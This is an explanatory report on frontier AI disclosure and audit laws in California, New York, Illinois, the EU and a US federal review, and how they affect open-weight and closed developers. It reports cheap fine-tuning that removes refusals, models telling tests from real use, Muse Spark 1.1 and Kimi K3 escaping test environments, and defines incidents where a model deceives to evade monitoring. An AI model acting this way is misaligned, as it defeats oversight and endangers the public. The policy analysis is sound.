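# Transparency and audit requirements for frontier AI and their effect on open and closed developers

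## Open and closed models, and what disclosure and audit rules are

Transparency and audit requirements for frontier AI are legal duties on the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Transparency rules require a developer to publish safety information or report it to an authority. Audit rules require it to have an independent party check its claims and practices. California and the European Union already have transparency rules, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Some developers let anyone download their models while others keep them on their own servers, so the same duty can be easy for one company to meet and difficult for another.

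### Weights, training and access

A large AI model is, in practical terms, a very big file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define how the model behaves. During training, a computer processes a huge amount of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions.

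Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The amounts vary widely, even among leading models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5, a downloadable Chinese model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a closed model released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, more than eighty times as much. Epoch marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative.

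Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It adjusts the existing weights on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a company's own code or a hospital's notes, and normally costs a tiny fraction of the original training run. A person or company that fine-tunes someone else's model is called a downstream modifier.

With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer. Customers use the model through an app or a paid interface called an API. With an API, the customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and gets an answer back, and the customer pays by the amount of text. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Notion, a maker of note-taking software, which builds one of its features on Anthropic's Claude models in this way. A developer can also publish a model's weights and still charge for running it, as Alibaba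 does with its Qwen models, according to the same paper.

### From closed to fully open

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a range from secret to completely open models. At one end are systems that only the developer's staff can use, followed by hosted products and APIs, then downloadable weights, and finally weights released with all the training data and code. Zhang draws the important line at the point where the public can download the weights, which makes a model open-weight.

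An open-source model has to meet a stricter test. The Open Source Initiative, in *ATO 2026* (2026), sums up its definition of open-source AI as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. Definitions differ on data. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) counted a model as open source only if its training data and code are released with the weights, as they are for OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. He placed Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, because Nvidia releases much of the data but not all. The Open Source Initiative asks only for a "data recipe", but Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), found none in the sixteen notable open releases it examined. Mozilla does give an example of full release, by a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

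Licence terms can also keep an open-weight model from being open source. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 under a custom licence, which *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) examines. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse". Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement, and every user must accept a policy on permitted uses. Anyone can download the weights, but the usual definition of open source does not allow a licence to forbid particular uses.

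Outsiders can study how an open-weight model behaves, but they learn little from the release about how the developer made it. An open developer can therefore still have much to disclose under safety rules.

### Why a release of weights is final

A closed developer that discovers a problem after launch can tighten its filters, cut off a customer, watch for patterns of abuse or switch the model off. Zhang lists these as the powers a developer gives up when it publishes weights. Copies then sit on machines the developer doesn't know about. Taking down the original download page does not remove those copies, and a corrected version reaches only the users who choose to install it.

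The safeguards are no more durable. Part of a commercial model's protection is separate software, such as a filter that screens questions and answers, which someone running the weights on their own computer can leave out. The rest is a trained tendency, stored in the weights, to refuse certain requests, and further training can weaken it. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. They also report that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens refusals by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change.

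Developers can make safeguards harder to remove, or at least release a safer model to begin with. According to documentation that Lambert quotes, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the model would have to withstand misuse without the guardrails of a full product. Meta also advised users to add their own guardrails, but it cannot make them do so. Legal terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people used Meta's earlier open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

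### Disclosure, evaluation, audit and licence

Public debate tends to confuse these four things, so an example may help to separate them. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

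A **disclosure duty** requires a developer to publish a claim or the grounds for it. The law might require the developer to publish a summary of its test results, or its safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks. Readers then know what the developer asserts and perhaps why, but not whether it is true. The law may punish false statements, though only after someone discovers they are false.

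An **evaluation** tests the model itself. Zhang describes three main methods: automated question sets, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and trials that measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. For the pathogen claim, a trial might give one group of beginners the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how they do on a harmless stand-in task. A large difference would refute the claim. Finding no difference would support it, but only for those people, that task and that amount of time. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could make evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

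The claim also depends on what "novice" means. A biology student with a year to spare and a curious teenager with a weekend could both be called novices, but the claim might be true for only one of them. Zhang mainly argues that developers leave such assumptions vague and should specify a hypothetical attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing begins.

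An **audit** is an independent check of the developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, normally with access to information that the public lacks. An auditor of the pathogen claim would check whether the developer ran the trial it described, whether it tested the version it later released, and whether the raw results support the published conclusion. The auditor may repeat some tests but does not have to. The result is an opinion, and the confidence it deserves depends on what the auditor saw and what it took on trust.

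A **licence** here means a permit from a public authority, not the copyright licence attached to a downloaded model. Under a licensing law, the developer would have to satisfy the authority that the claim holds before releasing the model, and the authority could refuse. If disclosure, evaluation or audit reveals a problem, the developer can still release the model unless another rule forbids it. On biological and similar misuse, Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and seldom prescribed technical measures.

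### The market in late 2026

Anthropic leads among closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, on December 3, 2026. In mid-October, Lambert had also placed an Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, ahead of a group of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder.

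The top open-weight model on the same index is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 337. The top American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, at 323. The American position was much weaker until October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection announced its model Beam. Lambert wrote that without those two models, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one.

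Several companies sell closed models and also release open-weight ones. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but published gpt-oss in 2025. Google has the closed Gemini and the downloadable Gemma. Alibaba, best known for its open Qwen models, offered Qwen3-Max only through its interface. Meta, which changed its release policy in 2026, released the closed Muse Wonder and the weights of Muse Spark Open within days of each other. "Open developer" and "closed developer" therefore describe how a company releases its most capable model, and by that test Meta is now a closed developer.

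Customers want weights for flexibility and price. Amazon (2026) says its customers want to run models on their own hardware or adapt them with their own data. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest survey by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, gives a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for the open-weight GLM-5.2, against $50 for Claude Fable 5.

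Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead (Lambert and Brand, 2026). By mid-August 2026, Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Google had 418 million for the year and Meta had 227 million (Fortune, 2026). Counts of derivatives, the altered versions that other people publish, vary by source. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer figures of 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, and the autumn survey puts Qwen above 170,000. Alibaba's own total for Qwen is over 300,000, about twice the summer figure.

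These numbers are weaker evidence about frontier models than they seem, because most downloads are of models far smaller than the ones frontier laws are about. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, another Chinese account of Hugging Face data, reports that 1.5% of the site's models account for 99.2% of downloads. Where the size is known, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion.

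### Measuring the gap

Raschka gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days, or about three months. For Ergo it was 177 days, or about six months. Earlier open flagships launched 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) behind, so the gap looks fairly constant rather than about to close.

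Epoch AI instead averages the lag over a period. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better, allowing for statistical noise in the scores. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

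Both estimates probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Epoch notes that closed developers do not always release their best systems, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Amazon's results for Ergo show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon had no motive to choose tasks that made its own model look bad, so Ergo's twenty-point deficit there is fairly persuasive evidence.

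Open models may lag closed ones by a little longer in computer hacking, one of the abilities that worry governments most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the hacking lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, released in June, down from 6 to 10 for earlier models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 about equal in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, and in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Most of these estimates fall between three and seven months.

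### Two questions

A lag of a few months is short compared with the delay a law could cause. If a mandatory check had delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro by three months, its lag at launch would have more than doubled. A similar delay for closed developers alone would have helped open developers catch up. This raises the questions of how disclosure and audit rules shift competition between open and closed developers, and whether they change anyone's decision to publish weights.

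The other question is how outsiders can check whether claims about a closed model's safety or ability are true without getting access to the secrets behind it. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun a test on an open-weight model, although the training data and the developer's internal records usually remain private. With a closed model, outsiders see only what the developer lets them see. Developers have some good reasons for caution, because competitors would like to have the weights and a detailed account of a pathogen test might be dangerous.

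## Which developers the rules reach

A rule's effect on competition between open and closed developers depends first on which of them it covers. California, New York and Illinois apply nearly the same test, based on a developer's revenue and the amount of computation it used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets a computation threshold ten times lower and has no revenue test. None of these laws exempts frontier developers that publish their model weights, but a voluntary US federal review does, at least as officials first described it in August 2026.

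### The state test

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays its heaviest duties for another year. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats the three laws as one template. It calls them a de facto national standard because developers will offer their frontier models in those states as well as everywhere else.

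To meet the test, a model must first be a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A chess program would not qualify, however much computation went into it.

The next step is the compute threshold, which a model crosses if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The same number appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, Grok 4 used about five times the threshold, while Kimi K2.5 would have needed about seventeen times as much training compute to reach it. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

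The company must also be a "frontier developer", and this requirement treats companies that modify a model differently from those that originally developed it. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same wording. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10²². The altered model may well count as a frontier model, since the total includes the original run, but the company is not a frontier developer because it has used only a ten-thousandth of the threshold amount.

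The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a little less clear. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but omits the phrase about the computing power that person has used. The natural reading gives the same result, but the specifications include the original training run, so a lawyer could argue that that run's computing power also counts for someone who modifies the model.

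Finally, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and, in Illinois, pay for an annual audit. The rest have fewer duties, mainly writing a basic report on each new model and reporting serious incidents.

A developer's affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. An AI laboratory inside a big advertising business therefore counts as large even if its models earn nothing. Having rich investors doesn't make a start-up large unless one of them controls it.

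In New York and Illinois, the fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never published its report would be breaking the law but would not face those fines.

### What the state laws leave out

None of the three laws exempts open weights. All of them define "deploy" as making a model available to someone else for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and publishing weights allows all four. Supplying a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, and Illinois also excludes supplying one mainly for research. A developer would find it hard to defend a public download as a research release if the licence also allowed commercial use.

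The exemptions are narrow. New York excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California has no equivalent, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

A more important omission is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, but MultiState reports that the final one does not. A distilled model now falls under the law only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. This probably helps open developers more than closed ones, because developers who are behind have the most to gain from imitating the leaders. It also means that a model with abilities that worry legislators can fall outside the law.

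In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider the views of the open-source community, among others, and whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. Outsiders often can't verify this at present, because few developers publish their training computation and others have to estimate it.

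The laws' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm from information that people could already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's open-weight model that would give the same answer. This matters especially to open developers, because defenders of open release often argue that a model adds little to what is already available. To the extent that they mean what other models provide, the argument doesn't work under this definition.

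### Foreign developers under state law

The state definitions don't depend on where a company has its headquarters. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState suggests that this wording could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade. SB 53 has no such wording. Illinois uses similar words only for its registration duty, although Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), interprets them as limiting the whole law.

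A Chinese company that publishes weights for anyone to download makes them available to New Yorkers too, so a large enough model would seem to be covered. Collecting a fine would be harder, because New York's attorney general would have to sue a company that may have no office or assets in the United States.

American companies that host Chinese models are easier to reach, but they did not train the models and so are not frontier developers. But New York and Illinois both set a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a registration on file, and neither law defines "large frontier model." Only large frontier developers have to register, so the penalty probably applies only to them.

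### The EU AI Act

The EU law, adopted in 2024, covers a broader category, general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this category includes models trained with more than roughly 10²³ operations that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings the heaviest duties, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also place a smaller model in this class because of its abilities or its number of users, whereas none of the three states can extend its law to a model below the compute threshold.

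Open-source models get a partial exemption. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

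A developer loses the exemption if it makes money from the model, for example by charging for access. The Commission's guidelines also rule out licences that allow only research or that require larger users to sign a separate agreement. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has such a clause, so the model would probably not qualify.

The exemption matters little for frontier models because it no longer applies once a model has systemic risk. It is useful mainly for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, such as Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴.

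Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, but a well-funded company that retrained an open model for months could exceed it. In California or New York, the same company would have no duties until it had used more than 10²⁶ operations of its own.

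The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including by offering it for download, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU, unless its model qualifies for the open-source exemption. A developer can avoid these obligations by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. Under the guidelines, whoever builds the model into a product for Europeans is then treated as the model's provider and takes on the obligations instead.

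These duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then. The Commission could not impose fines for violations until August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which would work much better against a closed model than against weights that people have already copied. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, but they did not target the 10²⁵ threshold.

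### The federal review

The US federal government has no comparable law. It has an executive order, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and a framework that agencies wrote to carry it out.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, is about hacking. It directs agencies to build classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", so coverage depends on what a model can do, not on training computation or revenue. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not mention open weights, and it states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

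The exemption for open models comes from the framework, which the White House has kept private. Officials finished it at the start of August and previewed it to selected companies on August 4. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Three people familiar with the policy also told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026) that open models would be exempt. Ramkumar (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026) reported that the review would probably reach OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

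Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. By August 13, the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), relaying a WIRED report. The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is unclear whether open models are still exempt. If the change went through, an open model would probably be covered only when it matched the best closed models at hacking, and the estimates given earlier put open models several months behind.

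Chinese developers are a separate problem because a voluntary scheme depends on companies that want to cooperate with the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

American companies may face more pressure to take part in the review than the word "voluntary" implies. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns later, and OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials completed the framework. If a closed developer waited the full 30 days, it would lose about a third of the three-month lead that Raschka measured in December. It could lose less, because the government could test while the company finished its own preparations.

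Federal rules could also replace some state duties. Illinois will treat a developer as complying with its whole act if the developer meets a state-approved federal standard, which must include equivalent independent audits. California and New York let a federal standard replace only their incident reporting duties. The voluntary review, as reported, includes neither audits nor incident reports, so it is unlikely to qualify in any of the three states.

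### Five developers compared

The differences are easier to see with five imaginary developers, all of which offer their models in the three states and in the EU.

The closed leader trained its model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and has billions of dollars in revenue. The mixed company has similar revenue and two models above 10²⁶ operations, one closed and one open-weight. The American start-up has $50 million in revenue and has published the weights of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese laboratory has published a model trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, the same scale as Kimi K2.5. The modifier has fine-tuned the start-up's model with 10²² operations and published the result. The table treats all three state laws as fully in force, and its federal column follows the August 4 reports.

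| Developer | California, New York, Illinois | EU AI Act | US federal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed leader | Heavier duties, including the Illinois audit | Systemic-risk duties | Covered if its hacking ability is state-of-the-art |
| Mixed company | Heavier duties for both models | Systemic-risk duties for both models | Closed model covered on the same condition; open model exempt |
| US open-weight start-up | Lighter duties; no framework or audit | Systemic-risk duties | Exempt |
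| Chinese open-weight laboratory | None, because the model is too small | Basic duties, fewer if the licence qualifies | Outside the scheme |
| Downstream modifier | None in California or New York; probably none in Illinois | None as a model provider | Outside the scheme |

The start-up's duties vary the most between jurisdictions. In the United States it has the lightest set of state duties and no federal review. In Europe it belongs to the same class as the closed leader, because the EU test does not depend on revenue and the open-source exemption no longer applies. If the start-up had used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have fallen outside the state laws but still faced the full EU duties. The same is true of any model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. An American open developer that wants to avoid heavy regulation therefore has more reason to worry about EU rules than about California's.

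A company that develops both open and closed models gains nothing under the state laws by publishing weights. It would gain something under the federal review as first reported, which, oddly, would treat two models with the same abilities differently depending on whether the company planned to let people download them.

If the Chinese laboratory used more than 10²⁶ operations to train its next model, the state laws would apply to it on paper, and if it also had more than $500 million in revenue, it would have the same duties as the closed leader. A state would still face practical obstacles to collecting a fine. It would also have trouble proving that the laboratory had passed the computation threshold, because there is no reliable public figure for the training computation of the newest Chinese models.

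The modifier is the most troubling case because the version of the model most likely to be dangerous gets the least scrutiny. Suppose the modifier used its 10²² operations to train away the model's refusals. The start-up had to publish a report on the original model, but nobody has to publish one on the altered version. New York and California require a new report on a "substantially modified" model only when a frontier developer releases it, and the modifier isn't one. Its computation also falls far below the EU threshold of one third. Still, there is good reason to exempt modifiers, since hundreds of thousands of altered models exist and most are harmless.

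### Should open models be exempt?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if the risks grew. NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. By that standard an exemption should be provisional, and the case for it weakens as open models improve.

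The argument returned in the summer of 2026 over Chinese models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed possible restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models by distillation. The campaigners argued that open models promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to their own needs. Nvidia staff also took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nvidia makes open models and also sells the chips that people need to run them.

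MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he denies that this justifies exempting them from safety review. He argues mainly that a model's behaviour doesn't depend on how its developer distributes it. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing that version from tests that version 1.1 would have to pass. He adds that the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

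The usual reply is that testing an open model is futile. Anyone can remove its safeguards, sometimes in minutes, so the government would approve one model and criminals would use another. MacCarthy himself supplies an example. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, whose guardrails someone had removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. (MacCarthy does not discuss whether the answer would have worked.)

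He responds that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distilling their abilities into a new model. That is true but not very convincing, because a closed developer, unlike an open one, has a chance to notice and cut the customer off. Fine-tuning a closed model normally happens on the developer's own servers, and distillation requires a great many questions.

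A better answer to the futility argument is that it applies only to tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A government can instead test what the model can do once its refusals are removed. For an open model, that test is more informative, and it has to come before release. On this view, the ease of removing safeguards is a reason to test open models differently, perhaps more strictly, rather than to exempt them.

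Testing has little effect, though, if nobody can act on a bad result, so MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail testing. That would need an act of Congress, because the executive order creates no power to license or block a release. Critics such as the reporter Tony Peng object that a ban would stop law-abiding American companies while others downloaded the weights abroad. MacCarthy answers that most people get open models from sites such as Hugging Face and run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, and that US law can reach these sites and companies.

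MacCarthy is probably right about the largest models. A model as big as Muse Spark Open will not run on an ordinary computer, so a ban on American hosting would shut out many casual users. It would do less against small models, and very little against a foreign government or a criminal group with its own hardware. MacCarthy concedes that facilities outside US jurisdiction are the main gap, and he hopes that cooperation with China can close it. He also thinks the exemption weakens the American position in those talks, because the US could otherwise offer access to its market in return for safety testing.

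### The complaint about secrecy

Critics also object to the framework's secrecy. In September 2026 more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. Officials had previewed it to selected companies, but generally not to smaller or open-source developers.

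This disadvantage is small under the framework as first reported, because an exempt company loses little by not knowing the rules of a review it doesn't have to undergo. Even the companies that were shown the rules did not learn exactly what "state-of-the-art" meant. The disadvantage would be much greater if the White House extended the review to open models, because a start-up would then have to plan an irreversible release around a standard that its largest competitors had read but it had not. The government has a fair reason to keep the hacking tests classified, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. The reason for classifying the basic rule on which companies are covered seems weaker.

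## What each disclosure duty asks of open and closed developers

The state laws and the EU AI Act are public, unlike the federal framework. Most of what they require is paperwork, which is nearly the same for a downloadable model as for a hosted one. The duties differ in practice because a developer that has released its weights may be unable to learn the facts it must report, or to keep promises about how people use the model.

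Who receives a disclosure also matters, because rivals can normally use only what developers publish. They publish some documents on their websites, send others in confidence to an authority such as California's Office of Emergency Services, and supply others to customers who build on their models. If a company publishes a careful account of how it tests whether its models help with pathogens, a competitor can copy the method for free.

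All three states let a developer redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website. California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. California's duty already applies, New York's begins in January 2027 and Illinois's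 begins in January 2028.

The lists of topics are almost identical, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

None of the states limits how much risk a framework may accept, but they do require the developer to follow its own framework. A large developer that breaks its framework can be fined, in California up to $1 million per violation. A closed developer can keep a promise to suspend accounts that repeatedly ask for help with pathogens, but an open developer that made the same promise could not keep it for anyone running the model on their own hardware.

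An open developer has to rely on measures it can finish before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or withholding a model that scores too high on a test. The laws permit this because they specify the topics a framework must cover and leave the content to the developer. But a closed developer can use the same measures and add monitoring, filters and account bans. It can also apply an improved framework to a model already in use, whereas an open developer can apply it only to the next release.

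Fining developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise little. That reason is probably stronger for open developers, which cannot correct an overconfident promise about a model people have already downloaded.

### The report at release

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report has seven items:

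- the developer's website
- a way to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A competent employee could write this disclosure in an afternoon, and it contains almost nothing that a download page wouldn't. An open developer can list restrictions on use as easily as a closed one, but is much less able to enforce them.

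Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow their framework. A system card, the technical document many developers already publish with a model, satisfies the duty if it contains the required items. The Illinois General Assembly also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format to make developers' claims easier to check.

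An open developer has to get its risk assessment right before release, while a closed developer can make up for a poor one after launch. A good assessment of an open model also has to include what other people will do to the model. The laws do not say this directly, but they define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "deployment" of a model, and deployment includes making it available for modification and copying. An assessment that tested only the intact model, with its refusals in place, would leave out a foreseeable part of the risk. A regulator could object to such an assessment, but would have to argue from these definitions because no state prescribes the test.

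All three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Outsiders are more likely to catch an open developer in a false statement, because they can rerun its tests on the published weights.

Closed developers may have to write more reports than open developers, because they often improve a hosted model without renaming it, and each substantial modification requires a new report. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so it has some freedom to limit how many reports it writes.

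The EU's versions of the framework and the report are more confidential. Its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of systemic-risk models a way to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the code sends its framework and a detailed report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and publishes summaries only where they are needed to manage the risk. Rivals would therefore learn less from the EU report than from a summary published in California, even though the report is much fuller.

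### Incident reports

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law reserves this term for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through certain routes such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
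- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In New York the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

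These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public will see only anonymised totals and general findings, in annual reports that start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A rival would have trouble learning anything useful from them.

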